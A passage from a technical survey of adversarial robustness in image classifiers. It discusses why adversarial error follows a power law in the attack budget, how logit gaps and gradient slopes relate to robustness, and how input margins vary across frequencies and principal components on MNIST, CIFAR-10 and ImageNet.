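The MNIST networks included thousands with randomly chosen architectures of up to four hidden layers. In the shuffled-label experiment, the researchers assigned the images random labels, trained a network until it had memorised every label, and attacked the training images. The exponent was still 1.2, so it doesn't depend on the network having learned what digits look like.

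The power law holds only at small budgets. On ImageNet it held up to a budget of about 0.2, a fifth of one brightness step, which is too small a change to store in an ordinary image file with whole-number brightness values. At that budget, every ImageNet network had already lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy. The curves flatten at larger budgets, where Cubuk and colleagues suggest a different mechanism applies. On CIFAR-10 the law held up to a budget of 1, an eighth of the usual budget.

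The curves also cross. Two ImageNet networks adversarially trained on one-step attacks were much more robust than ordinary networks at larger budgets, but at a budget of 0.2 they lost more accuracy than NASNet-A, an ordinary network that had the best accuracy on unaltered images.

### From a gap to a threshold

Like DeepFool, the explanation treats the network as linear over short distances. Let h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … be the logits at an image x in descending order, and let Δ₁ⱼ = h₁ − hⱼ, so that Δ₁₂ is the logit gap. Suppose the attack takes a step of ℓ2 length ε in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The logits then change by about εΓ, where

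Γ = JᵀJg / ‖Jg‖₂.

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each pixel, and g lists how fast the loss changes with each logit. By the chain rule, Jg is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Dividing Jg by its length gives the direction of the attack, and multiplying a step in pixels by Jᵀ gives the changes in logits.

The gap between the top class and class j closes at the rate Γⱼ − Γ₁, so if this rate is positive, the gap reaches zero when the budget is

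ε̂ⱼ = Δ₁ⱼ / (Γⱼ − Γ₁).

The smallest of these thresholds, ε̂, estimates the step size at which the prediction changes. Like the linear formula for the input margin, it is a gap divided by a slope. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, −1), one can set the top logit to w·x = 2 and the other to 0. The attack moves x against w, so the top logit falls by 5 per unit of length while the other stays at 0. The threshold is 2/5 = 0.4, the same as the exact ℓ2 margin.

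The estimate is approximate for real networks. Cubuk and colleagues compared it with the measured threshold for every MNIST test image and found that the two agreed more closely at smaller thresholds.

The slopes differ from image to image and are hard to analyse, because they depend on the whole Jacobian. So the researchers borrowed a device from physics, the mean-field approximation, and replaced each Γⱼ with its average ⟨Γⱼ⟩ over the dataset. They also kept only the runner-up, since it was the first class to catch up in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50. This leaves

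ε̂ ≈ Δ₁₂ / (⟨Γ₂⟩ − ⟨Γ₁⟩).

The denominator is now one number for the whole network, so the share of images that an attack breaks equals the share whose logit gap is at most ε times that number. Cubuk and colleagues report that this cruder estimate was still strongly correlated with the measured threshold on MNIST, but they show a scatter plot and give no correlation coefficient.

### How many gaps are small?

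To predict the exponent, one also needs the distribution of the gaps near zero. Cubuk and colleagues derived it by treating the N logits of an image as independent draws from a single distribution, with density p and cumulative distribution F. The joint density of the largest logit r₁ and the j-th largest rⱼ is then

N(N−1) · C(N−2, j−2) · F(rⱼ)^(N−j) · [F(r₁) − F(rⱼ)]^(j−2) · p(rⱼ) · p(r₁),

where C(N−2, j−2) is the number of ways to choose j−2 of the N−2 remaining logits. The factor F(rⱼ)^(N−j) is the probability that N−j logits lie below rⱼ, and the square bracket, raised to the power j−2, is the probability that j−2 logits lie between the two. When r₁ and rⱼ are only Δ apart, the bracket is about p(rⱼ)·Δ. The density of the gap is therefore proportional to

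Δ₁ⱼ^(j−2) for small Δ₁ⱼ.

For the runner-up (j = 2), no other logit has to lie between it and the top logit, so the density is constant near zero instead of falling to zero. For the third-ranked class, one other logit has to lie in between, which makes the density proportional to Δ near zero. Integrating the density shows that the share of images with a gap of at most t grows as t^(j−1) for small t.

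For example, if ten logits are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the largest two are within t of each other with probability 1 − (1 − t)¹⁰. The largest and third largest are within t of each other with probability 1 − (1 − t)¹⁰ − 10t(1 − t)⁹.

| Gap from the top logit to | At most 0.01 | At most 0.02 | Ratio | Ratio as t goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the second | 9.6% | 18.3% | 1.9 | 2 |
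| the third | 0.43% | 1.6% | 3.8 | 4 |
| the fourth | 0.011% | 0.086% | 7.6 | 8 |

In nearly one in ten sets of random logits, the top two are within 0.01 of each other. If the gaps between the top two logits for images are distributed the same way, and FGSM and PGD succeed when they close the gap, adversarial error should grow in proportion to ε, as it roughly does.

Real logits aren't independent. A network that gives "cat" a high score tends to give "dog" a fairly high one too, so Cubuk and colleagues checked the result on trained networks. For every network and dataset, the density of the runner-up's gap was nearly constant close to zero. The exponents for lower-ranked classes increased with rank, but for the lowest ranks they were often not whole numbers, which the researchers attributed to correlations between the logits. For small gaps, the distribution for NASNet-A on ImageNet looked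 essentially like that of five million sets of random logits.

### What an exponent of 1 does and doesn't show

The match with random logits is not very surprising, because it requires only a mild condition on the gaps. Let f be the density of the logit gap over a set of images. If f is continuous and f(0) is positive and finite, the share of images with a gap of at most t is about f(0)·t when t is small, so the exponent is 1. The logits don't have to be independent, and the classifier doesn't have to be a neural network. Gaps with a uniform, exponential or half-normal distribution would all give an exponent of 1.

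Even without considering logits, if the boundary is smooth and passes through a region where there are data, the share of inputs within ε of it is proportional to ε for small ε. Bungert and Stinson (2022) proved a precise version of this for two classes in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*. They showed that as the attack budget ε shrinks, the penalty that adversarial training places on a boundary, divided by ε, approaches the boundary's perimeter weighted by the densities of the data.

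Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out when the growth stops being linear. They consider two classes and let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. Let β be the smoothness of η in its roughest direction. For β up to 1, this means that η changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power β. Let α describe how rare ambiguous inputs are, so that the share of inputs with η within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α. They compare the error under attack with the lowest possible error without one. The part of this excess that comes from the attack grows, in the worst case over such data, as

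ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1, and as ε if αβ > 1.

At αβ = 1 it is linear too, except for a logarithmic factor if β exceeds 1. With β = 1 and α = ½, the exponent is ¾. It falls below 1 because η can be so rough that the more likely label changes repeatedly over short distances. A classifier must either follow these changes, which adds boundary for an attacker to exploit, or smooth them over, which adds ordinary errors. This trade-off would remain even if the distribution were known exactly. The exponents of Cubuk and colleagues for FGSM and PGD are therefore close to what one would expect of any classifier on reasonably regular data.

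An exponent near 1 rules out a gap between the boundary and the nearest images. With such a gap, the error would stay at zero until the budget was large enough to cross it. If the density of margins fell to zero in proportion to ε^k, the exponent would be k + 1. Taken at face value, the exponent of 1.3 for PGD on MNIST means that the density halves each time ε shrinks tenfold. Evidently there is no gap even for training images with random labels that the networks have memorised.

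However, we can't test the mean-field step with the exponent. If every image has its own slope S = Γ₂ − Γ₁, the attack succeeds on images with Δ₁₂ ≤ εS. For small ε, their share is about f(0) · ε · (the average of S over images with tiny gaps). This is proportional to ε even if the slopes differ a thousandfold, as long as the average is finite. If nearly tied images have unusual slopes, the mean-field theory predicts the wrong amount of error but still the right exponent. The scatter plot of individual MNIST images is therefore better evidence for the theory than the power laws, although it covers only one easy dataset.

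### The exponent that the theory leaves unexplained

The least-likely-class attack, with its exponent of about 2, is harder to explain. If it succeeded only when the least likely class overtook the top one, the order-statistics result would predict an exponent of 9 for ten classes and 999 for ImageNet's thousand. An exponent of 2 would fit the third-ranked class, but nothing in the attack singles that class out. The attack also causes an error whenever any wrong class ranks first. For a nearly tied image, that class will usually be the runner-up, which would again suggest an exponent of 1. Cubuk and colleagues call the exponent anomalous and do not derive it.

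A plausible explanation is that they define adversarial error as a difference between two accuracies, so a wrong prediction that the attack happens to correct offsets a right one that it spoils. FGSM and PGD use the correct label to push predictions away from it, so they are unlikely to correct a wrong prediction. The least-likely-class attack doesn't use the correct label, so when it pushes a nearly tied image across the boundary, it may well turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

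Suppose inputs x are spread evenly between −½ and ½, the label is positive with probability ½ + x, and the classifier predicts positive when x > 0. An attack that uses the true labels can move every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary to the other side, which lowers accuracy by ε + ε². A second attack moves every input within ε of the boundary to the other side, whatever its label. Accuracy at position x then drops from ½ + |x| to ½ − |x|, a loss of 2|x|, and the total loss is 2ε². With ε = 0.01, the two attacks lower accuracy by 1.01 and 0.02 percentage points. With ε = 0.02, they lower it by 2.04 and 0.08 points, so doubling ε about doubles the first loss and quadruples the second.

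The same contrast appears in published theory. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, studied classifiers that give an input the majority label among its k closest training examples. Moving test inputs a distance ω in random directions added an error proportional to ω², because the effects of the movement mostly cancel. A deliberate form of corruption also added an error of order ω², but with a larger constant. Zhang and colleagues cite a related result for attacks that don't depend on the fitted classifier, where the exponent is β(1 + α). When α = β = 1, that exponent is 2, while their own exponent for worst-case attacks is 1.

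None of these results covers the least-likely-class attack directly, because its direction depends on the network. The cancellation also requires the two labels to be about equally common among nearly tied images, and exponents as high as 2.5 would need another cause. But the idea is easy to test by counting spoiled and corrected images separately, since each count should grow roughly in proportion to ε. On memorised training images, where there is nothing to correct, the exponent should fall to about 1.

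### The slope that the theory averages away

In the mean-field formula, the adversarial error at small ε is f(0) · (⟨Γ₂⟩ − ⟨Γ₁⟩) · ε, where f(0) is the density of logit gaps at zero and ⟨Γ₂⟩ − ⟨Γ₁⟩ is the average slope. Two networks with the same gaps can therefore differ greatly in robustness, even though the error grows linearly with ε (an exponent of 1) in both. If both have 10% of their images per unit of gap near zero, and the average slope is 5 in one and 50 in the other, an attack with ε = 0.01 lowers the first network's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and the second's by 5.

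The slope also appears in guarantees of robustness, such as one that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews. A network's Lipschitz constant L is the largest change in its logits, taken together as a vector, per unit of change in the input. With both changes measured in ℓ2, the difference between two logits can change by at most √2·L per unit, so

input margin ≥ logit gap / (√2·L).

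A large gap guarantees a large margin only if L is small. The bound can also be very loose, because L is set by the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be much steeper than the slope between the input and the nearest boundary.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, proved that however large the gap and however low the loss at a point, a classifier's logits can change arbitrarily fast around it. Fast-changing logits don't necessarily mean that the boundary is close. For example, a classifier with the logits sx and 0 has a gap of s and a slope of s at x = 1, but its margin there is 1 for every positive s. The theorem shows that the gap alone can't certify an image as safe, but how often the gap is misleading in real networks is an empirical question.

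Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, came closer to answering this question by using separate gradients for each image. They divided the gap between the logits of the correct class and a rival by the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the two logits' gradients. Under a linear approximation, this ratio is the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that closes the gap. They then compared the predicted share of images that would survive an attack with the actual share.

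| Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | Predicted to survive | Survived an attack on the loss | Survived an attack on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

The prediction is excellent for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, even though its budget is far beyond the range of the power law on ImageNet. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, it is almost 39 points too low. Shafahi and colleagues call it a good ballpark figure for MNIST, which overstates its accuracy. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is nearly a third of the brightness range, and the slope at the original image may not hold over that distance. Agreement on the total also doesn't show that the formula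 correctly identifies which images are robust. Still, the gap and the slope together predict robustness at a useful budget in at least one case.

### Making the gaps larger

If small gaps caused vulnerability, training a network to have larger gaps should make it more robust. Cubuk and colleagues tried this by adding to the loss a constant λ times the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the penalty pushes the network toward confident predictions.

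On MNIST, with λ = 4.5, the logit gaps grew and fewer images had small gaps, but the exponents of the distribution near zero stayed the same. Accuracy under white-box attacks, in which the attacker can use the network's gradients, improved with and without adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network also became more robust and kept its clean accuracy of 94%. On a version of MNIST that doesn't use the arrangement of the pixels, clean accuracy fell by 0.8%.

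The penalty didn't significantly improve robustness against black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's gradients. A network whose boundary had moved away from the images should resist those attacks better too. But the penalty doesn't require the boundary to move, because a network can lower its entropy by scaling up its logits. White-box accuracy can then rise through gradient masking alone. The researchers also measured most of the white-box gains with the least-likely-class attack, which their theory of the runner-up doesn't cover. The experiment therefore supports the theory only weakly. The researchers turned to network architecture because of the black-box result.

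Automated architecture search combined with adversarial training produced a CIFAR-10 network with 93.2% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. At a budget of 8, the two networks were about equally accurate under white-box PGD (50.1% and 50.0%), but the new network was more accurate under black-box PGD (75.0% against 64.2%). Among 9,360 candidates from a similar search, robustness depended strongly on clean accuracy and only weakly on the number of weights. Architecture can evidently change how much an attack reduces accuracy, which is the part of the curve that the exponent doesn't describe.

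Shafahi and colleagues took the opposite approach to the entropy penalty by using label smoothing, which trains a network towards less certain targets, for example by giving each wrong class a small share of the probability. On MNIST, label smoothing alone reduced the slopes, but the gaps also collapsed, and robustness fell slightly. When they also added random noise to the training images, the slopes fell far more and robustness rose sharply. On CIFAR-10, combining noise with label smoothing or a penalty on large logits gave about 50% accuracy under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

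*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) cites later studies that found label smoothing hides gradients and resists only a few attacks, so the 50% may be too high. But if raising and lowering confidence can both improve white-box results, the size of the logit gap can't determine those results.

### Gaps after adversarial training

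Adversarial training is a cleaner test because it does make networks more robust, and it also shrinks their logit gaps. Shafahi and colleagues found this on MNIST, where the differences between gradients shrank far more than the gaps did, so the ratio of logit gap to gradient difference rose. They attribute the smaller gaps to the loss function, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A network attacked during training makes more mistakes, so training favours less confident predictions.

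Seguin and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version classified 94.5% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. The adversarially trained version classified 74.0% of unaltered images correctly and 41.5% under attack. Yet its logit gaps were much smaller, with a peak at zero and few above five. Ranking the two networks' robustness by their typical gap would therefore give the wrong order.

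Within the adversarially trained network, however, images with large gaps were much more likely to survive an attack. This fits the finding of Ngnawé and colleagues that gaps and input margins rank images similarly in most networks of this type. In the ordinary network, the gap did not predict survival because no image survived. A smaller attack budget might have revealed some relation, like the one Cubuk and colleagues found on MNIST.

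Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found a similar relation between gaps and robustness across several versions of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the methods that give extra weight to images near the boundary did better than plain adversarial training against PGD but worse against the strongest attack in AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training produced two groups of training images, one with small gaps under attack and one with large gaps. The weighted methods produced a single peak near zero, so they had reduced the gaps of the easy images without increasing those of the hard ones. A loss designed to enlarge the small gaps gave better results against AutoAttack. Gaps can therefore be informative when networks are trained in similar ways, but a larger gap isn't sufficient by itself, because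 Kanai and colleagues' own guarantee requires the gap to be large relative to the Lipschitz constants.

Is the distribution of gaps enough to make a network robust? Seguin and colleagues tested something close to this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the logits of a "teacher". A student that saw only unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with an adversarially trained teacher, reached an accuracy of 30.4% under attack. The researchers then altered the teacher's logits before training new students:

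| Logits given to the student | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top class kept, all others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's wrong answers corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Values from the robust teacher, class order from an ordinary one | 87.9% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the training targets had the same logit values as the robust teacher's, and therefore the same distribution of gaps, but the values were assigned to classes differently. The student had no robustness. Keeping the top three classes in place preserved almost 80% of the robustness, and keeping the top seven preserved about 99%. A student needn't match its targets exactly, so its gaps on test images may have differed from the teacher's. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the distribution of gaps determines robustness. Which classes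 the network treats as similar for each image evidently matters too.

### Are the networks uncertain?

Cubuk and colleagues originally concluded that adversarial examples are mainly due to networks' inherent uncertainty about their predictions. They argued against depth as the cause, because linear classifiers follow the same power law, and also against the high dimension of the data. Their conclusion fits the images that are misclassified at the smallest attack budgets. The top two classes for these images have nearly equal scores, and the attack usually only has to raise the second above the first.

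The distribution of logit gaps doesn't explain why images fail at ordinary attack budgets. Seguin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified every image under attack, including those with large gaps, while the adversarially trained network was less certain and more robust. A shared exponent also can't rule out input dimension as a cause. In a linear classifier, the slope under an ℓ∞ attack is the sum of the absolute weights. Adding pixels with weights of similar size therefore makes the slope steeper and every margin smaller for the same gap, but the exponent can stay at 1.

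In the abstract of a 2018 workshop version, Cubuk and colleagues write only that the distributions of logit differences have a universal form and that this leads to the power law, leaving out the claim about uncertainty.

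## In which directions are margins small?

Margins are small in the directions that a network uses to tell the classes apart. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, these are mostly low spatial frequencies, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 are about equally sensitive at all frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain both patterns by proposing that networks place boundaries only along directions that distinguish the classes. In their experiments, margins grew when information was removed from the training data. But networks also ignore some useful information, so a large margin in some direction doesn't prove that the data carry no class information there.

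### One informative direction in a hundred

Nobody knows all the informative directions in real images, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first built a dataset with one informative direction that they chose themselves. Each of 10,000 training examples had 100 coordinates. One coordinate was +5 or −5 depending on the class, and the other 99 were random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then applied a random rotation to the whole dataset so that the informative direction didn't line up with any single coordinate.

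A network with 10 hidden layers of 500 units classified all the test examples correctly. The table lists its margins for 1,000 examples next to those of the logistic regression mentioned earlier, which was trained on the same kind of data.

| Allowed directions | Deep network, median | Deep network, 5th to 95th percentile | Logistic regression, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The informative one | 2.50 | 1.74 to 3.22 | 2.49 |
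| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 4.85 to 31.6 | 38.3 |
| Three noise dimensions | 102 | 30.7 to 230 | 193 |
| Three random dimensions | 27.9 | 17.2 to 80.6 | 12.1 |

The margin of 2.50 doesn't match the paper's definition of the dataset. With the classes at +5 and −5, a boundary midway between them would be 5 away from each. The paper describes the measured margin as half of the feature size, and the logistic regression also has a margin of about 2.5, so the classes were probably at ±2.5 in the experiment. This doesn't affect the comparison between directions.

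The network's median margin in three noise dimensions was about 40 times its median margin in the informative direction. Noise in three dimensions has a typical length of only 1.5, so the boundary there is far beyond any of the data. When the attack could combine all 99 noise directions, the median margin fell to 12.4, not much more than the typical length of the noise in those 99 dimensions (about 10). The network is nearly invariant to most noise directions, but much less so to the worst combination of them.

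The logistic regression was about three times as robust as the deep network to changes in the noise directions. The pattern is therefore not specific to deep networks, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call it a desirable property for any classification method.

### Why the other margins stay finite

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain why margins are finite even in the 99 directions that carry no information. They use a linear classifier that takes a single training step from zero weights. Its weight vector is then the sum of all the training examples, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1.

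Let the informative coordinate be ±a, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let N be the number of examples. The informative coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so its weight is Na. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so it mostly cancels, but it leaves each noise direction with a random weight whose standard deviation is σ√N. The classifier therefore uses these directions even though they carry no information about the label.

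Let ξ be the margin along the informative direction divided by the margin in an m-dimensional noise subspace. In this ratio, the factor |w·x| from the linear formula cancels, which leaves

ξ² = (σ² / Na²) · χ²ₘ,

where χ²ₘ is a chi-squared variable, the sum of m squared standard normal variables. Its average is m. The margins in the noise directions therefore become infinite only with infinitely much data, and four times as many examples make them about twice as large relative to the informative one.

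The paper derives this law in its proof, but the proposition states Nσ²χ²ₘ, without the division by N²a². With the experiment's numbers, the law in the proof, with a = 2.5, makes the margin in the informative direction about 160 times smaller than in three noise dimensions, whereas the version in the proposition would make it about 150 times larger. For the logistic regression it was 77 times smaller, which is reasonable agreement with the law in the proof, since many training steps had shaped the regression's weights.

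Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also use the proposition to argue that even a linear classifier would show fluctuations like those of the deep network. That doesn't follow, because the ratio ξ is the same for every input and is random only because the training set is drawn at random. The logistic regression's margins in three noise dimensions varied by only 9% between the 5th and 95th percentiles, while the deep network's varied by a factor of 7.5. The proposition explains why the margins are finite, but their wide spread in the deep network must come from a curved boundary, from DeepFool's errors at long distances, or from both.

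### Margins by frequency

For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the windows of DCT coefficients described earlier and measured the margin in each window from low to high frequency. A LeNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. The margins of a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 were much more even across the spectrum. (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are large convolutional networks.)

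The curves looked similar for other convolutional networks trained on the same data. They also looked similar for training and test images, so the pattern is not a result of the networks memorising their training images.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues why CIFAR-10 is different, and suggested that the blurriness of its images might be the reason. They guessed in reply that the cause was aliasing. Shrinking a photograph without smoothing it first makes detail too fine for the new pixel grid reappear as a false pattern at another frequency. The makers of CIFAR-10 may have shrunk their photographs this way, which would have moved information into the high frequencies of the small images. The dataset's documentation doesn't specify the shrinking method.

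The difference in image size might also matter. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles of a pattern across its width. In a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, patterns with 16 or fewer cycles all fall within the first two of the fourteen windows, so even the highest frequencies in CIFAR-10 would count as low on ImageNet.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how strongly a network's top logit responds to each frequency of an adversarial perturbation. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 responded most to high frequencies, while those trained on ImageNet or TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, responded most to low and middle frequencies. New networks trained on shrunken images from the two larger datasets behaved much like those trained on the full-size images, so small image size alone doesn't seem to cause the CIFAR-10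 pattern. The test is weaker evidence about aliasing, because the result depends on how the bicubic filter used to shrink the images treats fine detail.

Maiya and colleagues also provide independent evidence about which frequencies carry class information. They randomly deleted 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the frequencies from the training images, then tested the trained networks on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest frequencies had almost no effect except on CIFAR-10. As the data claim requires, networks have small high-frequency margins on CIFAR-10, where the high frequencies are useful.

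### Removing frequencies from the training data

Margins and information agree across three datasets, but this is only a correlation, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues intervened on the data. They kept only the 16 × 16 lowest-frequency coefficients of each CIFAR-10 image, a quarter of the total, and trained new networks on these low-pass images. The networks had very large margins at high frequencies. The same happened when they continued training a network on low-pass images after it had been trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, so training can remove boundaries as well as create them.

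The networks' accuracies on the two kinds of images support this reading of the margins:

| Network | Ordinary training, ordinary images | Ordinary training, low-pass images | Low-pass training, ordinary images | Low-pass training, low-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.5% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

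Removing an image's high frequencies moves it along high-frequency directions, often across a boundary of an ordinarily trained network. A network trained on low-pass images has no nearby boundaries in those directions, so restoring the high frequencies doesn't hurt its performance and even improves it slightly.

On MNIST, they instead deleted the 14 × 14 lowest-frequency coefficients, a quarter of the total. A ResNet-18 trained on these high-pass digits had large margins at the low frequencies and smaller ones at the high frequencies that ordinary networks don't use. It classified 98.7% of high-pass test digits correctly, compared with 99.5% for a network trained and tested on ordinary digits.

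In a further experiment, the researchers made one network lose its high-frequency boundaries and then regain them. They first trained a DenseNet-121 on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10 together, one keeping only the lowest-frequency quarter of the coefficients and the other only the highest-frequency quarter. They then trained it for 30 more passes through the low-frequency copy alone, and finally for 30 through both.

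| Stage | Accuracy on low-frequency images | Accuracy on high-frequency images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both copies | 86.6% | 57.3% |
| After further training on low frequencies only | 87.8% | 10.0% |
| After further training on both | 86.1% | 59.1% |

In the second stage, accuracy on the high-frequency images fell to chance for ten classes, and the margins at high frequencies grew. The old boundaries disappeared even though they had not noticeably reduced accuracy on the low-frequency images. In the third stage, these boundaries came back. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as the network trains on the features that support it. They connect this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose an old skill when they learn a new one. The experiment can't show whether the network recovered something it had kept or learned the task again,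 because it didn't include a new network trained for the same 30 passes.

### What the filtering doesn't separate

Filtering removes the class information in a band, but it also removes all other variation there, and either change could explain the larger margins. In a linear classifier trained by gradient descent from zero, the weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. If every input is zero in some direction, the weight in that direction is also zero, and the margin there is infinite whatever the labels are. Convolutional networks would not necessarily behave the same way, because each of their small filters responds to many frequencies at once.

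The synthetic dataset separates the two explanations because its noise directions vary without carrying information. But another reviewer thought the dataset was too simple to show what happens with real images, and called the causal claim only tenuously supported. After the researchers replied, the reviewer said the concern was reasonably alleviated but still asked for more careful wording about cause and association. Randomly swapping the high frequencies among training photographs would be a closer test, because it would keep the variation in that band but break its link with the labels.

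### Information that networks leave unused

The high-pass MNIST result also limits what the data claim can mean. A network can correctly classify almost every digit from the high-pass images, so those frequencies are informative. Yet ordinary MNIST networks have large margins at high frequencies, and a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary digits classified only 15.7% of the high-pass ones correctly. High frequencies are informative in ImageNet too. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on heavily high-pass-filtered photographs reached about 50% accuracy, although people could see almost nothing in the images.

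A small margin in a direction indicates that the network uses information in that direction, but the margin doesn't have to be small wherever the data contains information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge this for MNIST, where they say the high frequencies may contain information that the network doesn't use.

One could defend the claim by calling a direction discriminative only if the network exploits it, but the claim would then be close to true by definition. The paper's formal hypothesis comes near to this, because it defines the discriminative directions at a boundary point as the smallest set, built from differences between training examples of the two classes, within which nearby margins are much smaller than outside it. The interventions avoid the problem because the researchers chose what to delete before they measured anything.

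The size of a margin also doesn't measure how informative a direction is. In their reply to the reviewers, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that they had never claimed margin size was proportional to informativeness, and that margins can vary greatly among discriminative directions. They expect only that the invariant directions have the largest margins.

Two classifiers can make no errors on the same data and still have their smallest margins in different directions. Suppose that all examples of one class are at (1, 10) and all examples of the other are at (−1, −10), so either coordinate alone identifies the class. A linear classifier with weights (1, 10) has a score of 101 at the first point, which gives a margin of 101 along the first axis and 10.1 along the second. With weights (10, 1), the score is 20 and the margins are 2 and 20. The data therefore limit where a boundary can usefully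 be, while the training procedure and the architecture help determine which of the available features the network relies on.

### Directions in which the images vary most

The DCT is only one way to divide the input space, and one reviewer thought relying on it was the paper's main limitation. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) used principal components instead. The first principal component of a dataset is the direction in which its examples vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. For photographs, the leading components are mostly broad patterns of light and colour.

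Mouton and colleagues tried to predict which of several networks would be most accurate on new images, using only the training images. They used a public collection of 550 trained networks, divided into eight tasks. Within each task, they ranked the networks by mean margin on up to 5,000 correctly classified training images and compared this ranking with the networks' ranking by test accuracy.

Ordinary input margins were poor predictors. Their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.24 and was negative for two tasks. The average rose to 0.66 with "constrained margins", which are subspace margins within the first three to eight principal components. For one set of CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.80. The exception was a set of networks trained on CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), for which the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

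The average for constrained margins was computed with a version of DeepFool, and the one for ordinary margins with a single linear step, which had given better predictions for them. Constraining the directions also helps when both kinds of margin are computed the same way. It raised the average from 0.24 to 0.58 with a single step and from 0.09 to 0.66 with DeepFool.

Mouton and colleagues measured the margins of CINIC-10 networks in groups of ten consecutive components. The mean margin fell rapidly after the first few groups and was small from about the 100th to the 1,000th component. They suggest that the small margins in these middle components partly explain adversarial vulnerability. Margins rose again beyond the 1,000th component, but the researchers draw no conclusion from this because DeepFool had trouble finding any boundary within the permitted pixel range.

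The leading principal components carry a lot of information about the class and correspond to the lowest frequencies, yet margins in them are comparatively large. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found small margins at those frequencies, but much of the difference comes from the size of the subspaces. The lowest DCT window for a CIFAR-sized image contains 64 patterns in each colour channel, and the first few principal components cover only a small part of it. The margin in a window can't be larger than the margin in any subspace inside it, so one sensitive pattern among the 64 is enough to make the window's margin small, even if the classifier is robust along the leading components.

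Yin and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They added wave patterns of a fixed ℓ2 length to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time. An ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. Mouton and colleagues' results do conflict with the simple idea that more informative directions have smaller margins, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had already rejected that idea.

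### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Many researchers have assumed that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, and some built defences on this assumption, such as compressing images with JPEG to strip out fine detail. The frequency of a perturbation and the margins by frequency are closely related. For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation points along the weight vector, and the share of its energy (its squared length) in a band S is

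share in S = (full margin / margin in S)².

If the margin in a band is four times the full margin, the band contains one sixteenth of the perturbation's energy. Each window on CIFAR-10 has one sixteenth of the dimensions. A classifier that is equally sensitive in all directions would therefore have a margin four times the full margin in every window, and its perturbations would have a flat spectrum. For networks that are close to linear over short distances, an even margin curve and a flat spectrum are nearly the same finding.

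Yin and colleagues found such a flat spectrum for an ordinary network when they attacked every CIFAR-10 test image with PGD and averaged the frequency spectra of the successful perturbations. They still describe these perturbations as more high-frequency, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies and far less at high frequencies than a flat spectrum does. The dispute is therefore partly about what to compare the perturbations with.

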